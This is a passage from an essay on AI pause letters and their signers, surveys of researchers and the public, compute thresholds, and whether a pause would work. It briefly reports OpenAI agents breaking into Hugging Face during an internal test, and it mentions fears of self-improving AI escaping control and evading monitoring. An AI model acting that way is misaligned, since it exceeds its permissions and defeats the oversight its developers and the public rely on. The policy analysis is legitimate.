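By then, an open letter was making the same complaint about self-interest that critics had made about open letters. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes a gap between the company's safety branding and its attempt to "consolidate power". CAIS's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, so it had seen Anthropic's lobbying firsthand.

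The best recent evidence for the accusation is a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in October 2026. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have needed a supporting assessment from an independent evaluator and would have had to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected that in an emergency the government must be able to take a model down first and argue later, especially if the company has picked the evaluator. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

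Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft let states keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers and their common law on liability, and that it took its risk thresholds from California. He added that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, and he promised to revise the section on state laws. The draft does look self-serving in that it would have weakened rules. But it would have helped Anthropic's large competitors too, so it is not evidence of a plan to shut them out. Amodei had passed up a better chance to shut out competitors in July, when he declined to support a ban on Chinese open models, which compete with his own. He did ask for tighter controls on chips and on copying American models, which would hurt the same Chinese competitors.

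Calvin then published a list of nine complaints, and Amodei replied on 21 October, four weeks before the MisAnthropic Statement made several of the same points. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the exchange. Amodei described Anthropic's huge computing deals and heavy spending on automated research as ordinary business. He defended dropping the company's promise to pause unilaterally as a matter of flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and two other episodes better.

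He also listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. The most striking one concerns Mythos, a class of models that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had it in February 2026 but kept it from general release until June, while it built stronger safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Four months is a long time in this industry, so the delay ought to count in Anthropic's favor. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions on the list were expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. None of the decisions addresses the statement's main accusation, that Anthropic is racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Amodei's answer to that is the race to the top, which only works if Anthropic stays in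 front.

The accusers also have interests. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, in 2023, for a salary of one dollar. The signers include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. The letter appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when bad news could do the most damage. These interests matter little to the charge of broken pledges, which readers can check for themselves. Whether Anthropic is "reckless" is a matter of judgement, and on that question a competitor's opinion deserves as much scepticism as Amodei's.

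## What do the signatures prove?

A critic could object that a list of names is weak evidence even if none of the signers had anything to gain from the letters. The list doesn't show how much the signers know about AI, why they signed, or how many other people saw the letter and didn't sign it.

### False names and famous names

Some of the signatures on the Pause Letter were forged. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cites a Vice report that the early list included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, though neither had signed. Few readers can have believed that Xi signed, but LeCun's name was more misleading. It looked plausible because he had signed FLI's letter in 2015, and since he had later become a leading sceptic, it seemed to show that the warning had persuaded an opponent.

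FLI responded by checking every new signature. Even a few forgeries can mislead readers, though they hardly affect a count in the thousands, because most readers go by the few names they recognise, and a prankster is likely to pick those names. The checks may also have greatly reduced the total. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts it at more than 50,000 within two months, but FLI's page now shows 31,810. The larger figure probably included signatures that FLI had not yet checked.

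A more lasting complaint concerns signers who are real but work in other fields. The Superintelligence Statement, whose signers include the Duke of Sussex, is the most open to it. The statement calls for scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition. The Duke's lack of expertise means he can't contribute to the scientific consensus, but it doesn't matter for public buy-in, where his opinion counts the same as anyone else's.

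In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and took their breadth as a sign that opinions were changing. Breadth has some value. If only the staff of AI safety groups had signed, a reader might suspect that they had talked each other into it, which is a less likely explanation for a list that also includes generals and evangelical leaders. But FLI sought variety, so the variety mostly reflects how it recruited. And a list collected in one month can't show a change, because there is no earlier list of the same kind to compare it with.

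Working in AI doesn't guarantee expertise about its dangers either. In one survey, 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Much of the case for extinction risk depends on this idea. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who hear them, or perhaps only people who are already worried read them. Whether they sign the letters or dismiss them, researchers can have distinguished careers in computer vision without ever having considered how an AI system might escape control.

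### Why the early signers signed

In spring 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who were taking a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the Pause Letter why they had signed it. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer with a connection to MIT, because they expected people there to notice an email from an MIT address. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 of the signers, and the others filled in online forms.

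Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several thought a pause was the wrong step anyway, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

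These signatories wanted the letter to get attention. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, said it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments, and said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

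Their worries were just as varied. Winfield complained of "bad engineering" and asked listeners to imagine a railway that ran on the motto "move fast and break things". Others mentioned people who grow attached to chatbots, criminals who clone a voice to fake a kidnapping, and armies that adapt language models for war. James Koppel, a programming researcher, worried most about human extinction, but many were closer to Vardi, who said "Doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with the dangers already present. But they all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast and with too little restraint.

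This undermines the view that the list amounts to a thousand expert endorsements of the text. A newspaper reader who saw Vardi's name would naturally have assumed that he wanted a pause and believed the letter's reasons for it. The signers in the study shared a much weaker belief, that somebody ought to slow down and that saying so in public would help.

But the study is also awkward for Gebru and other critics who blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism. The concerns that Struckman and Kupiec collected from signers included lost jobs, "AI colonialism", concentrated power and environmental damage, which is close to the critics' own list. One can fault these signers for supporting a letter that left out much of what worried them, but not for caring only about the far future. Critics also can't consistently claim that the signers share a fringe ideology and that they agree on nothing.

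Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was biased and "exceptionally small". They heard only from people who had signed, so they could not say what the rest of the field thought. Academics are more likely than company staff to have a public email address, and MIT is overrepresented by design. About a quarter of those they wrote to answered, and people with reservations may have been keener than others to explain themselves, particularly after several weeks of criticism in the press. The study therefore does not show that most of the letter's tens of thousands of signers had no hope of a pause. But a few cases like Vardi's are enough to establish that a signature can mean much less than agreement.

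The Pacing the Frontier letter partly solved this problem by publishing comments beside the names, which gave readers some reasons to weigh. On the evening of 28 July 2026, 70 of the 1,134 signers had left a comment, according to a copy of the list on *Pacing the Frontier*. Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her, even after she revised her predictions. Laura Weidinger argued that if "it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", a mindless race would be the wrong way to introduce it. But most signers gave no reasons, and 267, almost a quarter, did not give their names.

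### What a count can and cannot tell

Even if every signer agreed with every word, the length of the list would not tell us how much support a letter has. The number of signatures depends on four things, which we can multiply together:

signatures = size of the field × share whom the organisers reach × share of those who agree × share of those who then sign

Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers and 1,000 of them sign. If the organisers reached everyone and everyone who agreed signed, then only 1 per cent of the field supports the letter.

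Alternatively, the organisers may have written to only 2,000 researchers, of whom 1,200 agreed with the letter and 1,000 signed it. The list of signatures would look the same as in the previous case, but if the 2,000 were typical of the field, 60 per cent of researchers, or 60,000 people, would agree with the letter.

The count therefore gives a minimum level of support but no maximum. At least 1 per cent of this imaginary field supports the letter, provided that the signers are real, belong to the field and mean what they signed. Defenders who say that "the experts agree" because a thousand of them signed are guessing what the rest of the field thinks, and so are critics who reply that 99 per cent did not sign.

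Comparing the number of signatures with the number of employees at a company helps a little, because it shows what share of the staff signed. One rough tally, for example, found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. But the tally dates from the letter's first evening, when some employees may not yet have read it and others may have wanted to see what their colleagues did, so it doesn't show that the rest of the staff opposed the letter.

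### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey has an advantage over a petition because it also records the people who disagree. Its organisers decide in advance whom to ask, so we know how many did not respond.

The best-known survey of this kind, conducted in 2023, drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey was speculative and might have been biased towards alarm. The objection is worth taking seriously because only about 15 per cent of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

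We can work out how strong that effect would have to be. Suppose half of those who reply express a serious worry but only a quarter of the field shares it. The worried must then have been three times as likely to reply as everyone else, for instance 30 per cent of them against 10 per cent of the rest. That is a big difference, but possible. If only 1 per cent of the field shared the worry, as in the example above, the worried would have to be about a hundred times as likely to reply, which is not believable.

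Wording is a further difficulty, and surveys that seem to conflict have often just asked different things.

| Year | Researchers who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,778 | How likely is an outcome as bad as human extinction? | 38 to 51 per cent said at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording |
| 2023 | The same | Are good or bad outcomes of superhuman AI more likely? | 68 per cent said good |
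| 2024 | 1,580 | How likely is extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power? | More than half said at least 10 per cent |
| 2024 | 4,260 | Does AI bring more benefits or more risks? | 54 per cent said benefits, 9 per cent risks, 33 per cent about equal |

The last of these surveys comes from University College London. Tech Brew (2025) reported its results and noted that the researchers surveyed had responded before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving an answer. Karanam, a member of the team, titled a piece on the survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

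The figures on benefits and risks can't support that answer by themselves. Someone can expect AI to do far more good than harm and still see a real chance of disaster, just as a patient may agree to an operation that will probably cure them but could kill them. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and 48 per cent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore both optimistic and worried, so a headline that reported only one of those views would be accurate but misleading.

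People who doubt the technology can also favour caution. In a smaller survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Yet 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence.

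None of these results shows whether researchers want what the Pause Letter's signers asked for. In 2023, researchers were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though they broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should have higher priority. So most of the field supported the 2015 letter, whose signers asked for such research, while the Pause Letter very likely lacked majority support.

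That may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Critics can no longer assume that only the people who sign letters support restraint. Still, "slowing or stopping" combines two very different positions, since some researchers may want companies to take an extra year over each model and others may want to shut the companies down. The answers also depend heavily on what kind of slowdown researchers imagine, because it is easier to favour one that binds every company and country than one that binds only your own employer. Because this survey and the one from 2023 drew on different groups of people, the gap between their results is a poor measure of how far opinion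 has moved.

Interviews give less precise numbers but explain people's reasons better. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and whether it would set off an explosive acceleration. The interviewers chose people who worked at the leading companies or had published on the subject, so the interviewees were well informed, but most already had a reason to take the idea seriously. The result therefore doesn't show that 80 per cent of the field holds the same view.

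Together, the surveys are better evidence than any of the letters. They make it very hard to argue that only a noisy fringe worries about catastrophe. They don't show that most researchers expect a catastrophe, and they can't show that the researchers are right, since nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

### Polls of the public

When FLI launched the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025, it also published a poll of American adults. Of those polled, 64 per cent thought that nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5 per cent wanted fast development.

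The thirteen-to-one ratio compares two figures that leave out almost a third of the respondents, who chose neither side. The larger figure also combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would allow it once somebody had proved it safe. Few people would tell a pollster that a powerful new technology should go ahead before anyone has shown it to be safe. A question that mentioned a downside of holding the technology back, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead, might well have produced a smaller majority.

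Wording matters especially when people have thought little about a subject. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked for the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent, or 1 in 20, when people answered with a percentage, but around 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Answers that vary this much with the format don't reflect a settled estimate, so a poll about extinction measures people's mood at best.

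Other pollsters have since found a similar mood. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. FLI's figure was also 64 per cent, but the questions differ, so the match is a coincidence. The AP-NORC question is fairer because it offers answers in both directions and attaches no condition to any of them. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, a finding also reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). About as many wanted protecting workers to be a high priority, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing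 with China.

These results support a slowdown more strongly than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But a ban on superintelligence alone would leave most AI work untouched, so someone could favour the ban and still give that answer.

Public opinion is poor evidence about whether AI will escape human control, but it is relevant to the Superintelligence Statement in a way that it isn't to the other letters, because the signers made public consent one of their two conditions for lifting the prohibition. A poll is a reasonable way to measure that consent, and in 2025 the public evidently did not consent.

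### Agreeing on the words

Vardi signed a letter that he mostly disagreed with. The signers of the MisAnthropic Statement, by contrast, could all accept its few lines while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Both Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Guillaume Verdon, the movement's founder, signed it.

Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes this to vague wording and describes what some of the signers wanted. Verdon has shown little interest in slowing AI down for safety. He objects to Anthropic's growing power and fears that it will use regulation to force its safety requirements on everyone else. Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models can lead to superintelligence, also signed and said that his concerns were not limited to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety fears that self-improving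 AI could escape human control.

The Center for AI Safety and Verdon want different outcomes. If Anthropic stopped its research on self-improving AI but kept lobbying for safety laws, the Center for AI Safety would get most of what it wanted and Verdon very little. If the company stopped lobbying and built faster, Verdon might be content, but the Center for AI Safety would strongly object. A government that treated the list of names as a mandate would not know which outcome to pursue.

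The odd mixture of signers is more of a strength for the factual charges, such as the weakened safety pledges. When people who share no ideology all believe an accusation, ideology is unlikely to be the reason. But this only works if each of them has looked at the evidence separately, and a common dislike of the company could produce the same list. Verdon's signature adds little to the case on the pledges, because he has also accused Anthropic of being behind Jensen Huang's removal from Nvidia, and Dellinger notes that there is no public evidence for that claim.

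Sponsors of a letter are tempted to attribute shared reasons to signers who don't have them. On the day of the statement, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), with a summary that begins "Experts agree that the breakneck pursuit of recursive self-improvement". The title is fair enough, since the signers did accuse Anthropic of racing and of recklessness. But the signers include the founder of a movement for the fastest possible progress, so their signatures are no evidence that they agree about the dangers of breakneck speed.

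Missing signatures are also hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who founded Trillium Labs and campaigns for models that anyone can download, wrote that he believes Anthropic is "power seeking" and fails to acknowledge the risks it creates. He didn't sign because the statement was "too strong for my taste". He seems to agree with more of that text than Vardi did with the Pause Letter, yet only Vardi counts as a supporter. The two men differ in how they feel about signing words they wouldn't have chosen.

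Others may have stayed away out of fear. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote that numerous AI safety groups had privately told him and his colleagues that they agreed, but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. If so, the list understates support for the statement among the people who know Anthropic best. Hendrycks understandably named none of the groups, but this means nobody can check his claim. He also organised the statement and would like its support to look large. Some of the groups may have told him they agreed only to soften their refusal, as people often do.

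An anonymous poll of safety organisations could settle the matter, and would also record those that thought the statement unfair. Organisers could also let people sign anonymously, as 267 AI company employees did in July. Anonymity makes signing safer, but readers can't see who is willing to be held to what the letter says.

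## Would a pause work?

Most of the early signers whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned did not expect anyone to pause. Many critics thought the laboratories would have been wrong to agree to a pause. They doubted that anyone could define which systems it covered or check that companies were complying. They expected rivals to keep working, and some thought a pause would make the world less safe.

### What counts as "more powerful than GPT-4"

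Margaret Mitchell told Reuters in March 2023 that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A model can write better code than GPT-4 but worse poetry, so power is not a single quantity. Developers also can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so they can't be sure beforehand whether the rule allows them to train it.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute answered within days that the pause covered models "larger than GPT-4", as measured by training compute. Compute has practical advantages as a measure because a company has to plan it months ahead and it depends on chips that an inspector could count. But OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

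Anthropic's figures for 2026 show that training compute has become a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 operations, less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, though they can do far more. A limit of 10^26, the reporting level in President Biden's order, would not have covered most of them. A limit at GPT-4's own level might still have covered many, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still exceed 2 × 10^25.

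A fixed limit on computation weakens over time, largely because methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a given amount of computation can achieve what once took about 2.4 times as much after six months, and about 530 times as much after three and a half years. To hold ability steady, a regulator would have to cut the limit to 41 per cent of its starting value after six months and to a sixth after a year. Compute was a usable measure for the short pause that the signers wanted, but a fixed limit would work poorly as a permanent ceiling.

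A company can also make a model much more capable without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A laboratory could therefore obey a ban on large training runs and still build a model more powerful than GPT-4, which the letter's wording forbids.

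Other measures have their own problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross them only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which also carries safety risks. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on their successors they do. These tests more directly measure what people fear, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

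In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define the work that a slowdown should restrict. They wanted a definition that companies could not escape by relabelling their projects and that experts would apply consistently. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both tests but would also restrict safety research. They settled for a narrower definition that errs towards counting harmless work as capabilities work, and acknowledged that no classification can be exact.

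Mitchell's question exposed a gap in the letter, but a rule can work even if its boundary is crude. A voting age of eighteen is a poor measure of many people's maturity, but it is easy to apply. In March 2023 only a handful of laboratories could train a model near GPT-4's scale, so few cases would have been in doubt. A long-term rule would need somebody with the authority to keep updating the boundary.

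### Could anyone enforce it?

The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that they did not explain how anyone would verify it. In their AI Snake Oil post, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the whole approach was wrong because it treated AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which governments can contain. Language models, they wrote, are orders of magnitude cheaper to build, the cost is falling quickly, and knowledge of how to build them is already widespread. They cited a four-gigabyte model, based on Meta's LLaMA and roughly as capable as GPT-3, that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air, and called containing such models a "non-starter".

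A pause could not stop people from running GPT-3-class models on laptops, but the signers had not asked for that. Such models were well below the signers' threshold, and running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. The harder question is whether companies could train the next, larger model in secret.

Spending at the frontier has risen, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20 and 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. An inspector could hardly overlook companies of that size. But at least 70 per cent of the computing power was elsewhere, and a hidden project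 would need only a little of it.

By a rough calculation, the computing to train a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run project might get 40 per cent of that. Training would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or some 24,000 chips running for four months, at $2 per chip-hour. Hobbyists and most criminals could not afford this, but governments and large companies could. Most of Anthropic's spending must go on other things, such as experiments and serving customers, and somebody who already knew the method could skip many of the experiments.

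Models that anyone can download provide evidence for both sides. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release, Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version roughly matched GPT-4 on many tests. After that, no government could recall it. But Meta had trained it on more than 16,000 H100 chips, and a cluster that size is much easier to detect than a laptop. Controls therefore have to take effect before a company publishes a model.

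*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a dangerous model might need less hardware than the inspectors watch for. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had written about "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have needed more than 10^26 operations. Whether such a treaty would work depends on how much computing it takes for dangerous abilities to appear, and that amount falls as methods improve.

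A pause would have been easier to enforce in 2023 than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, because it would have had to cover only a few companies with enormous data centres. Their argument is stronger for longer pauses.

### Would rivals carry on?

In April 2023 Bill Gates told Reuters that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". He also wondered who could stop, and whether every country would agree to. The Future of Life Institute's letter had asked every key laboratory to stop, but any of them could refuse. The most cautious laboratories would be the most likely to accept, and the others would then gain ground on them.

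Critics who doubt that a pause would work usually point to China. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which argues against the Superintelligence Statement, predicts that a Western ban would push research elsewhere and give China a monopoly, and that North Korea, terrorists or drug cartels might build superintelligence in secret. It proposes building a good superintelligence before anyone builds a dangerous one.

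The cartels are the least convincing part of the objection, given the sums involved. China is a serious competitor, but how much ground a pause would give up depends on how long it lasts and how large the American lead is. Amodei (2026) estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept up their pace while American ones made no progress, a six-month halt would use up between half and all of that lead, and a two-year halt would put China well in front. In March 2023 no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4, so a pause at that level would hardly have restricted China even if its companies had observed it.

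Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he does want companies to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, also takes competition from China into account but supports a pause. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group wants America to pause research immediately to buy time and show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

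Rivalry is thus an objection to a unilateral halt but a reason for a joint one, as *Pacing the Frontier* argues. It rules out a joint pause only if no agreement with China is possible or if China would cheat undetected. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be a much smaller step than a limit on training, but it would show that the two governments can agree on something.

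Martin gives another reason why the companies prefer "pace" to "pause". Many people in the industry believe that if someone can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will, which would make an indefinite halt pointless. This is hardly an objection to the Pause Letter, whose signers wanted a pause of only six months. A delay can be useful even if the technology is certain to come, just as extra time before a flood helps a town evacuate.

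### Could a pause make things worse?

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued against the pause in an online discussion on 7 April 2023. Ng had already written that better language models would help people in education and health care, and that only governments could stop every team from building them. He thought such intervention would set a terrible precedent. LeCun was willing to regulate products but saw no reason to slow down research.

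Ng is right that waiting has a downside, but the signers would have left GPT-4 and every earlier system in use, so people would have gone without better ones for six months. LeCun's distinction has become harder to maintain, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, which a rule about products would not have covered.

Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, made the fullest case that a pause would do harm in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued mainly against a government-imposed halt longer than the one FLI had requested. In her view, safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on the latest models and seeing what fails, and without new models they would fall back on theory, which had produced little in earlier years. She also expected a halt in some countries to push research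 to others with looser rules. Once the halt ended, she argued, companies would use all the resources they had built up during it, and AI would improve suddenly.

The objection about feedback is weak against a six-month pause, because researchers in 2023 had barely begun to understand GPT-4. It is strong against a ten-year pause. The better objection to a short pause is the risk of a sudden leap in progress when it ends. People call the saved-up progress an "overhang", and its size can be estimated.

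### How large is the overhang?

Suppose that ability depends on "effective compute", the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose also that efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and that hardware for the largest runs grows fourfold a year. The hardware figure comes from You's estimate of Anthropic's spending, which is only a rough guide to the size of training runs. At these rates, effective compute grows 6 × 4 = 24 times a year, or about 4.9 times in six months. Now suppose that the largest training runs stop for six months and that progress then resumes at its old speed. For simplicity, this example ignores the time that training takes.

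| What continues during the six-month halt | Gain from methods | Gain from hardware | Leap when it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and chip-buying at full speed | 2.4× | 2× | 4.9× | None |
| Research at a reduced speed (3× a year), chip-buying at full speed | 1.7× | 2× | 3.5× | 1.3 months |
| Chip-buying only | None | 2× | 2× | 3.4 months |
| Neither | None | None | None | 6 months |

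In the first case, the overhang cancels the delay, and the companies end up where they would have been without a pause. This case is close to what the Pause Letter's signers proposed, since they wanted to stop only the largest training runs and let other AI research and development continue.

If research and chip-buying continue at full speed, a six-month pause delays only the systems that would have appeared during it. If the first dangerous system needs three times as much effective compute as today's best, it would arrive in about four months without a pause and in six months with one, a delay of nearly two months. A system that needs 100 times as much would arrive after about seventeen months either way.

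The first kind of pause would not delay more distant dangers, but it can still allow more safety work before they arrive. Companies could move staff and idle chips from training to safety, and write the shared rules that the signers wanted while nothing more powerful was being trained. If companies instead used the chips to experiment with better training methods, the pause could even speed up progress.

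The second row may be more realistic than the first. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that some of the best new methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help more as training runs grow. Comparing such a method with an old one on ever-larger runs gives the impression of a stream of new ideas, when much of the gain comes from one idea and more computing power. If companies could not enlarge their runs, progress in methods would look much slower. Some estimates of yearly efficiency gains are also lower than those used in the first row. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests about 4.5-fold a year overall and 3-fold or less for pretraining alone, which would make methods about 2.1 times as efficient overall after six months, and at most 1.7 times for pretraining.

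A fivefold leap is less frightening than it sounds, because it is much smaller than the roughly seventyfold increase in operations from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But under the same assumptions, a two-year halt would lead to a leap of 24 × 24, or 576 times, which makes Belrose's fear very reasonable. Anyone who wants a long halt therefore has to restrict research and chips as well, or lift the limits in stages.

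Ng's objection conflicts with the overhang argument. If progress saved up during the pause makes up for the delay afterwards, patients and pupils lose only the better models they would have had during those six months. If they lose much more than that, the pause has also delayed the dangers. A critic can't fairly blame the pause for all the harm of a lasting delay while also arguing that AI would soon catch up.

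### What six weeks at Anthropic bought

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

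Lifland's estimate is much less favorable. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic stopped one kind of training while its research continued (see the first row of the table).

The two descriptions are compatible, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose from the delay and Lifland was describing what everyone else gains. Six weeks is a long time for Anthropic if a competitor is two months behind.

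A delay by one company also gains less time than a joint delay, because other companies keep going. Suppose Anthropic would have built the first dangerous system in month 20 and a rival would have built one in month 21. If only Anthropic loses six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the first dangerous system arrives one month later than it would have. If the rival was already ahead, Anthropic's delay gains no time. If both lose six weeks, the first dangerous system arrives six weeks later, and neither company loses customers or staff to the other. They would also find it easier to keep waiting.

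Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. Others thought an employee would expose such a trick, or pointed out that Anthropic had also moved many researchers to safety work. A company that announces a pause without letting anyone inspect it will face this suspicion.

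Amodei also proposed a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version as an experiment. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who signed the Pause Letter, was scornful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would total just twelve weeks.

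Forecasters have modelled several of these measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) examines waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In the second paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this.

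| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
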